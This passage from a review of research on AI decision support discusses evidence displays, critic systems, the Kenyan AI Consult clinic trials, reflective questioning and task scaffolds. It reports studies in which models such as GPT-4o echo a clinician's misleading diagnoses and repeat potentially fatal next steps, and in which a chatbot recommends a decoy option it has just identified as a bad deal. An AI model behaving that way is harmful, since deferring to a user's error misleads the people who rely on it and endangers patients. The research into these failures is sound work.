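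Le and colleagues suggest that people multiply each feature's weight by how important they consider that feature. A doctor who knows that dense hair on a skin photograph is irrelevant could set its importance to zero, whatever weight the model gives it. This is a sensible way to correct a model's known mistakes, but it can also discard good evidence. In the experiment described next, the instructions told people to treat kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning as less important because owners can easily change them. The weights already reflected how closely each feature was associated with price, so discounting a feature because it is easy to change would lose information.

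### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues tested weight of evidence with 302 lay people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person saw 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, described by six features, and divided 100 points between low, medium and high prices according to how likely each seemed. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions of the aid:

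- a recommended price band, with the weight of evidence for it
- the same evidence, without saying which price band it referred to
- no recommendation, but evidence for and against whichever price band the person selected

| | Recommendation | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
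| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Giving evidence for every price led to significantly better Brier scores and less overreliance than giving a recommendation, but significantly more underreliance. The time taken did not differ significantly. For the two groups that received no recommendation, the reliance rates measure only agreement.

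The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about six of the 12, and it was confident about three of those six. Someone who always followed it would therefore have been right half the time. This gave the researchers plenty of errors to study, but it makes following the AI look much worse than it would be with a system worth deploying. Evidence for every price lowered overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6.6, so if the AI were right often enough, people would do better with its recommendation than with evidence for every price.

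All three groups' average Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a person would get by always saying 50%. The paper describes overreliance as making the same wrong choice as the AI, but its formula counts every wrong answer on the houses where the AI was wrong. If the researchers used the formula, people judged 54% of the houses correctly with a recommendation, 52% with evidence for a hidden prediction and 61% with evidence for every price.

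Just hiding the prediction lowered overreliance by almost 20 points, and adding evidence about the other prices lowered it hardly any further. The extra evidence mainly helped people when the AI was right, since underreliance was 24.4% with it and 41.2% without it. Written comments from another 95 participants suggest this was because people who did not know which price the evidence referred to often ignored it and judged the house by its features.

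A fourth group, given both a recommendation and evidence for every price, would have shown whether the recommendation needs to be withheld. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle study included such a group. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group given only evidence, but its evidence threshold was lower than that of people without AI. Exploring the evidence took a long time in those puzzles, so the equal times for house prices may not hold for other tasks.

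Participants still chose wrong answers when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Hiding the prediction could not prevent this, because the evidence came from the same model, and anyone who adds up the bars for each price gets the model's prediction, even when it is wrong. The display was more useful when the evidence didn't clearly favor one price. For another house, the evidence for low and medium was about equally strong. Several participants noticed this and looked more closely at the house itself. They would have had less reason to do so if they had seen only one prediction and the evidence for it.

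People who explored evidence for every price did not feel significantly more in control than people given a recommendation. They also did not find the task significantly harder or like the aid significantly less. This supports neither Miller's hope about control nor his worry about effort. But each person used only one version and might have rated it differently after trying the other.

### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

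The accuracy of the AI was fixed in the house-price experiment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, varied it. They asked 140 lay people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 80% of the time. Half of the conditions used an AI that was right on 90% of the items, and the other half used one that was right on 65%. The researchers told participants which accuracy to expect. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the AI's help and gave a final answer. The AI played one of three roles:

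| Role | What the person saw after answering |
|---|---|
| Recommender | The AI's category, with the words for and against it highlighted |
| Analyser | Words for and against each category, with the two likeliest categories marked |
| Devil's advocate | Only words against the person's own answer, with another category to consider |

When the AI was 90% accurate, people were significantly more accurate with the recommender than with the analyser or the devil's advocate. When the AI was 65% accurate, people were most accurate with the analyser, but the difference was significant only against the devil's advocate. Ma and colleagues conclude that the analyser may be preferable when the AI is weak. Their data support this less firmly than they support using the recommender when the AI is strong.

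The errors are consistent with the house-price results. Compared with the recommender, both the analyser and the devil's advocate led to significantly less overreliance on the 65%-accurate AI, but significantly more under-reliance on the 90%-accurate AI. The overreliance figures for the 90%-accurate AI are unreliable, however, because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items. Each group also had only about 23 people, and the two AIs were different models, so they may have differed in the quality of the evidence they supplied as well as in accuracy.

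The devil's advocate objected to every answer, even those the AI agreed with. If a person gets 16 of 20 items right at first, it argues against 16 correct answers and four wrong ones. The person therefore cannot tell whether they are wrong from the fact that it objects, and only the content of the objection can help. Participants were reluctant to use it again at either level of AI accuracy. When the AI was 90% accurate, they also found it more mentally demanding than the analyser. An adviser that objected only with good reason would give the person more information, but its silence would then amount to a recommendation to keep the answer.

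The analyser was not neutral either, because marking two of the three categories effectively ruled one out. This is safer advice from a weak AI, since the right answer can be among its top two even when its first choice is wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a system could switch roles from case to case, recommending an answer when it is confident and otherwise analysing the options.

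### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence helps only if people look at it. In earlier studies of language models that linked to their sources, people clicked on the links at most 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people looked at the evidence much more often in the claim-checking experiment, where the 208 participants could open both documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Almost two-thirds of them did so for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than the AI's explanation (51.8%) or its verdict (41.1%).

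Convenience probably accounts for much of the difference, because the documents were one click away and the explanations referred to them. People who received no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation). This suggests that some people accepted the AI's account of the evidence instead of reading the evidence themselves.

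In the pilot study, the researchers asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers then asked people whether they would use its prediction or do more research, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. Under these conditions, people still used more than a third of the wrong predictions. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without them.

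The documents were also not sorted into points for and against, so participants had to judge each one themselves, and they sometimes judged by appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. A system that presents evidence for every hypothesis would need to protect people from this, since it will often have to present evidence for false hypotheses.

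### Tools and tests in medicine

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents EvaSKan, a working version of the skin-lesion tool. The user uploads a magnified photograph of the skin and selects one of seven diagnoses. The program marks features of the image, gives each a weight for or against that diagnosis, and shows five training images that contain the same feature. One version uses named features, such as "irregular streaks". Another finds its own features and labels them only by number, so the user has to work out from the training images what a label such as "Feature 3" refers to.

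The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives. On 140 test images, the best version with numbered features scored 80.6%, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary image classifier it was based on. Asking for evidence in this form therefore had little effect on the model's score. But the score measures whether the evidence as a whole points to the right diagnosis, and a model can reach the right diagnosis from features that a dermatologist would reject. The researchers left evaluation by specialists to later work.

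Small studies with other doctors have had mixed results. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to read X-rays alone, then showed them examples chosen to explain each possible diagnosis, without recommending one. The doctors, especially the less experienced ones, found this helpful and became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve notably. The added confidence, which the researchers regard as a benefit, is one only if the doctors had been underconfident. Otherwise, it makes them less likely to seek a second opinion when they need it.

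A later study, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), had a more promising result. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists first assessed 18 difficult X-rays of possible vertebral fractures on their own. They then saw a heat map for each of two opposing diagnoses, marking the areas of the image that supported it. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and the paper reports an accuracy gain of 24 percentage points. Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because weighing two opposing maps was too demanding. That would fit Klein's account, in which experts begin with good hypotheses and mainly need help testing them.

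The study compared the doctors' final answers with their own first answers, so some of the gain may have come from looking at a hard image twice. It also had no group that received a recommendation. The p-value is close to the usual threshold for significance and applies to one subgroup in a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Heat maps for both sides are also harder to produce than a heat map for a single verdict, because the system must find the strongest evidence for a diagnosis it rates as unlikely. Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, compared ways of doing this for vertebral fractures. Maps made with a generative model overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments. Measuring this overlap helps check whether the maps mark plausible places, but a plausible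 map for the wrong diagnosis could make that diagnosis more convincing.

A system can also present evidence against an answer it recommends. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that recommends psychological treatments and cites research that supports and contradicts each recommendation. Five psychologists rated the contradicting evidence 4.9 out of 5 on average for usefulness, and the system 5 out of 5 for its potential to save time. The evaluation did not test whether they made better decisions with it. High ratings from five people mainly suggest that professionals do not object to seeing the case against a recommendation.

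In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a study that directly compares giving people evidence for competing answers with giving them a single recommendation. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation and its explanation, then five more with two competing diagnoses. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get them from two rival systems that each present the case for one. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan. Everyone receives the single recommendation first, and the cases come in a fixed order, so any improvement in the second half could come from practice or from easier cases. The researchers acknowledge this order problem and suggest varying the order in future studies.

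## Giving feedback on the person's own reasoning

Evaluative AI responds to the hypothesis a person picks, but not to their reasons for picking it. Other systems respond to both the person's plan and their reasons for it. On the flight from Tenerife, a pilot might enter "Faro, because the weather is good and we have plenty of fuel". The program could reply that these reasons leave out the passenger, for whom the extra flying time could matter.

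The person states a plan, and the program compares it with its own information and returns gaps, objections or questions. The person then keeps or revises the plan, and can submit it again. This method goes further than asking the person for an answer before showing advice, because the person's answer determines what the advice is about.

### Critics before language models

Engineers were building programs that give this kind of feedback, called critiquing systems or critics, long before language models. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critic as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or final solution and critiques the solution. It recommends critics for open-ended problems, where nobody can program in all the relevant knowledge, and for users who are unwilling to hand over the decision.

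A critic can manage with limited knowledge because finding a fault is often easier than finding the best answer. A program that knows only how much runway an aircraft needs can reject an unsuitable airport, even if it can't choose a good one. But if the program raises no objection, the plan has passed only the few checks the program can make. A more capable critic can solve the whole problem itself and compare its solution with the user's. This is close to giving a recommendation, because a user who keeps revising until the objections stop will end up with the program's answer.

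One of the few early experiments on critics took place in blood banking. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff look for antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's red cells. They test the patient's blood against cells of known types and work out which antibodies would explain the reactions. This is difficult when an antibody is weak or there are several. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared medical technologists who used a critic with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

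Such a small p-value almost rules out chance, but it does not indicate how large the improvement was. The experiment also had no group that received recommendations, so it shows that a critic can be better than no help but not whether it is better than recommendations. The developers also adapted the program for teaching. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (2020) reports that 15 students whose instructor taught with it got 0% correct on a case beforehand and 87% correct on cases afterwards.

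### Feedback on a written plan

A rule-based critic can check only what users enter in a form it can process, such as menu choices. Language models can also respond to reasons written in ordinary prose. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build an assistant that does this and compared it with one that gives recommendations.

The 21 participants managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds many companies' shares. Eighteen of the participants had experience with this kind of investment. They first built a portfolio without AI, then revised it once with each of two assistants, in random order. The recommending assistant listed funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The feedback assistant asked for a written plan with reasons and returned it with comments in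 bold. For instance, when one participant planned to buy just one of two biotechnology funds, it pointed out that the two had different focuses and holding both would spread the risk. The researchers told it not to recommend specific funds, though it sometimes mentioned one as an alternative.

| | Feedback on a written plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 min | 8.6 min |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
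| Trades changed by or taken from the AI | 23% | 45% |
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

Participants took 18.0 minutes to build the first portfolio without AI. Recommendations cut that time in half, but feedback saved almost none of it, mainly because participants spent over eight minutes writing out their plans.

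The 23% and 45% are not comparable. The 23% is the share of trades that were not in the participant's written plan, some of which may have been changes of mind unrelated to the feedback. The 45% is the share of trades that the AI had recommended, including any the participant would have made anyway.

Reicherts and colleagues concluded that feedback led to slightly better decisions, but they ran no significance tests and their figures do not support this conclusion. The average number of countries held differed by 0.7, while the two averages have standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.9. With feedback, participants also spread their money more evenly across countries, but with recommendations they spread it slightly more evenly across industries.

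The researchers suggest that high confidence followed by low satisfaction may indicate overreliance on the recommendations. That is possible, but participants rated their satisfaction after seeing how the portfolio had performed over two years of invented prices, and a sensible portfolio could do badly in that time. The study also had no group that wrote a plan without receiving feedback, so any benefit might have come from the writing alone.

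In the interviews, participants who were still making up their minds found the feedback useful, while those who had worked out a detailed plan tended to dismiss it or read it as approval. One said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Another noticed that such confirmation could make him overconfident. Several disliked writing a long text, and some found the feedback too general to act on. They suggested giving a short reason for each trade instead, which would also let the feedback arrive before they had settled on a whole plan.

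### A background checker in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians already write down much of their reasoning in the patient's record, so a program can check it without any extra writing on their part. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with an instruction to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

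The alert came from AI Consult, a tool used by the clinic network Penda Health. Patients there mostly see clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version of the tool, in which clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. They did so in only about 60% of visits. A tool that runs only on request also cannot help clinicians who see no reason to use it, and Njeri might not have seen one.

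Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain. Whenever a clinician finishes entering the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

- green, a tick that means it found no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
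- red, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

The details of the interface mattered a great deal. Penda first tried checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed that standard. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians would wait in case an alert was still coming.

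To test the tool, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive it. The study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 records. The table gives results for the main seven-week period. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

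| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but the tool alone did not produce them. In the month before the main period, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not significant. Penda then coached clinicians, tracked how often they left red alerts unresolved, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the tool recorded alerts without displaying them. No group received coaching without the tool, so the study measures only their combined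 effect.

The colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. So by these physicians' standards, a clinician who took the green tick as approval of the treatment would have been wrong about a third of the time.

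Those standards were uncertain. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians also judged only the written record of each visit. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may have been in what they wrote down rather than what they did. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

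Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. It probably is, but clinicians may have learned partly to avoid mistakes and partly to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

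The tool had no clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 40% of patients in these calls, and patients' behaviour may be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% did, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

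A later trial examined patient outcomes more carefully. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although Penda staff were again among the authors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and coming to harm.

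Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Its results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

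The documented quality of care improved. Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But most of the patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up within two weeks even after imperfect treatment, so better decisions may have little effect on an outcome that is already rare.

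Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians judged 72% of their responses unjustified. These results mainly reflect under-reliance. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its figures may be closer to what an ordinary clinic should expect than those from the months of coaching.

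### Questions instead of statements

Valdemar Danry and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an AI should turn its explanations into questions. It might ask whether one case is enough to support the conclusion, instead of stating that the argument generalises from a single case. The person then has to work out the answer themselves. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that questions designed to prompt reasoning can make people better at recognising flawed claims.

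Such questions work less well when they are too general. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, reports results for 3,793 British and American adults who were given decisions containing well-known traps. Some had no AI, some could consult a chatbot if they wished, and others had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. For half of this last group, the chatbot was free to give its best answer. For the other half, it was told to help them reflect by asking questions and not to give answers.

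Each trap involved a detail that should not have affected the decision, and BIT varied it randomly. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Some had paid $300 for the hotel, and others only a $30 deposit. Neither payment was refundable, so the amount was not a reason to stay with the hotel. The table shows how far such details shifted people's choices, in percentage points. Smaller numbers are better.

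| Detail that should not matter | No AI | Direct answers | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on the hotel | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Whether a sensible taxi route had happened to cause a delay last time | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| An extra magazine subscription that was clearly a bad deal | 10 | 30 | 17 |

Direct answers significantly reduced the first two effects. They also removed more than 90% of the effect of a random number on people's guesses about daily births in the United States. But they significantly increased the effect of the bad subscription. In BIT's own trials of that scenario, the chatbot could correctly explain that the bad subscription was there to make the expensive option look attractive, and then recommend it anyway.

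The reflective questions did not significantly change any of these four effects, but they did make people more consistent when judging whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. The gap between approval of diverting a train and approval of pushing someone in front of it shrank from 71 points to 56. As BIT acknowledges, greater consistency is not necessarily an improvement, since there are moral reasons to treat the two acts differently.

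When a problem has a best answer and the model can produce it, stating the answer is an efficient way to help. The experiment was also a weak test of feedback on reasoning because the chatbot often had little to respond to. People had to send a message but did not have to explain their thinking. The chatbot's instructions suggested broad questions, such as what a successful outcome would look like. The fixed what-if questions in the earlier experiment on AI-written plans were similarly general and did not help.

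Only 6% of people without AI dropped out, compared with 30% of those who received direct answers and 35% of those who received reflective questions. BIT calculated that if the people who left were very different from those who stayed, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. When BIT later removed the AI and repeated two of the traps in new scenarios, the groups did not differ significantly.

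Some feedback only organises what the person has already found. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), people chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time. They could take notes and ask an assistant to summarise them. After each summary, the assistant asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. Some people received the gist, a short statement of how the options compared overall, and others received a summary that kept the details.

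Across two experiments with 54 people each, participants made more accurate choices with the assistant than without feedback, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would find anything useful. The gist helped people combine the facts more efficiently, and they seemed less inclined to search longer than necessary. Detailed summaries encouraged them to explore more. The assistant added no facts of its own, so it could not have alerted anyone to a fact they had not written down, and the benefit must have come from the summaries, the questions or the note-taking.

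Some questions from an AI don't make people think harder about their decision. Chatbots often ask clarifying questions to find out what the user wants before answering. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such questions on 180 people making everyday choices, such as which smart lock to buy. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the chatbot's answer. In two of each person's three tasks, the answer broke one of the stated requirements, for instance that someone could install the lock within a week.

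The questions gave the chatbot more information about the people who answered them, and those people were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better. But the questions also made them less critical of the chatbot. They spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the answer that one of the questions had covered. For example, if the chatbot had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and its answer respected that preference, they were less likely to notice that installation would take too long.

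### When the model adopts the person's error

Feedback is most valuable when the person is wrong, but this is also when their input can mislead the model. There were signs of this in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the model tended to echo a physician's first answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those conversations with GPT-4o. The model's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the physician's in 8% of runs without the physician's input and 79% of runs with it.

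For a more controlled test, they used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, some with several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions. Each version analysed the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and instructions to do its own analysis. Some lists came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, while others omitted it and included next steps that could harm the patient.

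With the expert's list, all 21 versions included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Part of this gain probably came from copying, since the answer was on the list. With the misleading list, they included it less often, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 14 versions. GPT-4o, the model behind both the Kenyan tool and the investment assistants, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely dropped. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it, but more reasoning did not consistently help the Claude models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

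The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Independent clinicians had rated the harm each misleading step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could contribute to a patient's death, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

Repeating a physician's conclusion back to them is worse than giving an unhelpful answer, because the physician may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. A confirmation should reassure someone only to the extent that the system is more likely to confirm a right answer than a wrong one.

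Suppose a physician's diagnoses are right 70% of the time. An independent system confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so its confirmation raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 70% to 91%. If the system instead tends to echo the physician, and confirms 95% of the right diagnoses and 70% of the wrong ones, its confirmation raises the probability only to 76%. A physician who believes this system is independent will still feel 91% sure, and will be warned about only 30% of their wrong diagnoses instead of 80%.

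To keep the person's conclusions from influencing its analysis, the model can analyse the case before it receives their answer, and then compare the two. Its analysis can still suffer if the person leaves out relevant facts. In the first Kenyan study, some patient safety reports concerned visits in which AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail.

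Lopez and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was to run the model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all versions, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%, but a rule this strict may also discard good suggestions that the model makes only occasionally. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models tested, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. It also takes much less computation than running the model 20 times. An interface could add the statement automatically, since the physicians who most need correcting may not feel uncertain.

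## Building a professional procedure into an AI assistant

An open chat assistant such as ChatGPT usually looks for gaps in a plan only if the user thinks to ask, whereas AI Consult ran in the background. On the flight from Tenerife, a pilot using a chat assistant might ask for the nearest airport but not whether a hospital near it can treat a heart attack.

### Knowing what to ask for

Subramonyam and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), divide this difficulty into three gaps. Users may not know what the model can do, how to word a request, or what to expect from the answer and how to judge it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the problem as a core challenge for designers. Better models can handle vaguer wording, but this does little to help users who don't realise they need to ask a question.

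*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, describes users who freeze in front of an empty prompt box. Vague requests get generic results, and overly specific ones constrain the model. The paper cites evidence that ready-made questions help.

A scaffold is a visible structure of the questions and intermediate analyses that a competent professional would work through. For a medical flight diversion, its headings might be the patient's condition, fuel, weather, runway, hospitals and traffic. The AI can present a finished analysis under every heading, or it can start with empty headings and fill them in as the user asks about them. With empty headings, the scaffold organises the work that the user and the AI do together, as well as the result.

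### An experiment on preparing for a negotiation

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses of a scaffold with open chat and with no AI. They recruited 800 members of the public online to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. Participants represented a fictitious aid organisation that wanted to bring food to a refugee camp, and their counterpart was the militia commander who controlled access. Both sides wanted the food to arrive quickly, but the organisation insisted on choosing who received it, while the commander wanted his guards to run the distribution and militia members and their families to receive rations.

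The facts were spread over 15 documents, some with conflicting claims, and participants had 15 minutes to prepare. Reading all 6,977 words in that time would have required 465 words a minute, roughly twice a normal reading speed.

The researchers adapted the scaffold from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators. Its three parts covered what each side demands and the concerns underneath, where the sides agree and clash, and what deals might work within each side's limits. Each participant used one of four versions of the system, assigned at random:

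| Version | Help available besides the documents |
|---|---|
| No AI | A notepad |
| Chat | A notepad and a chat assistant with access to all the documents |
| Prefilled scaffold | The chat assistant and a finished AI analysis under the scaffold's headings, with citations |
| Step-by-step scaffold | The chat assistant and the same headings, initially empty, which the AI filled in from the conversation |

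Participants then lost access to the documents and had 17 minutes to answer ten written questions. They could still see their notes, chat history and scaffold. The main measure was coverage, the share of relevant points that appeared in the answers to nine of the questions. Two experienced negotiators had listed the relevant points.

| | No AI | Chat | Prefilled | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
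| Participants analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Overall coverage | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of risks | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |
| Completed the study | 48.3% | 54.6% | 45.1% | 44.9% |

AI support of any kind added 3.65 percentage points of coverage (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 6.05). The two scaffolds together added a further 2.36 percentage points over chat (0.11 to 4.61). These gains are small, since the negotiators' list had 61 items and the scaffolds helped people mention one or two more than chat did.

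Most of the scaffolds' advantage came from the step-by-step version. The prefilled version scored only 1.0 point higher than chat (interval about −1.5 to 3.5, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations), while the step-by-step version scored 4.2 points higher (about 1.1 to 7.3). The step-by-step version also scored 3.19 points higher than the prefilled version, but the interval is −0.14 to 6.52, so the two may be equally good.

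Even people with a finished analysis beside the questions covered less than a third of the points. The researchers did not score the AI's analysis, so it is unclear whether it lacked the missing points or people failed to use them. Also, 44% of this group ran out of time while writing their answers.

### Dropout and grading

More than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study are missing from the results, and people were more likely to finish with chat than with a scaffold. If those who gave up on the scaffolds were weaker at the task, the scaffolds will look better than they are. If 18% of the people who finished with chat would have given up on a scaffold, that would explain the difference in completion rates. These people would have to score about 13 points below the rest of the chat group to account for the scaffolds' whole 2.36-point advantage. That seems unlikely, but a gap of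 one point would make the advantage statistically insignificant. Dropout is less of a concern when comparing the two scaffold groups with each other, because their completion rates were almost identical.

A version of GPT-5.6 graded the answers. The researchers tested it on 20 participants whose answers they had not used to develop it, comparing its grades with those agreed by two negotiators. Its F1 score was 82%, excluding the question about a proposed deal. A consistent bias would be a bigger problem than random grading errors, which largely average out over hundreds of people. The AI in the experiment also used GPT-5.6 models, and participants could paste text into their answers, so the grader may have been more likely to detect a point in the AI's wording than in a person's own. Twenty people, or about five per version, are too few to rule this out.

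### How the scaffold changed people's requests

People with open chat mostly used it to get through the reading. Of those who used the assistant at all, 79% asked it to summarise or explain material, and on average 31% of a person's messages were passages from the documents with no request attached. With the step-by-step scaffold, people asked for more analysis:

| Share of assistant users who asked for | Chat | Prefilled | Step-by-step |
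|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of their own side | 29% | 21% | 52% |
| Analysis of the commander's side | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| A comparison of the two sides | 30% | 22% | 62% |
| Help with strategy or a possible deal | 41% | 35% | 69% |

People with the step-by-step scaffold also sent more messages, but they asked for a wider range of analysis even over the same number of messages.

People who make a wider range of requests are not necessarily thinking more broadly. Those with the prefilled scaffold had little reason to ask for a comparison that was already on their screen. Comparing the step-by-step version with open chat is more informative, because neither group started with an analysis. However, the step-by-step version also pointed out a neglected topic after each message, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this hint from that of the empty headings.

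Among people who used the assistant, each additional kind of analysis they requested was associated with 2.66 more points of coverage. This correlation may not be causal, because diligent people may both request more kinds of analysis and write fuller answers.

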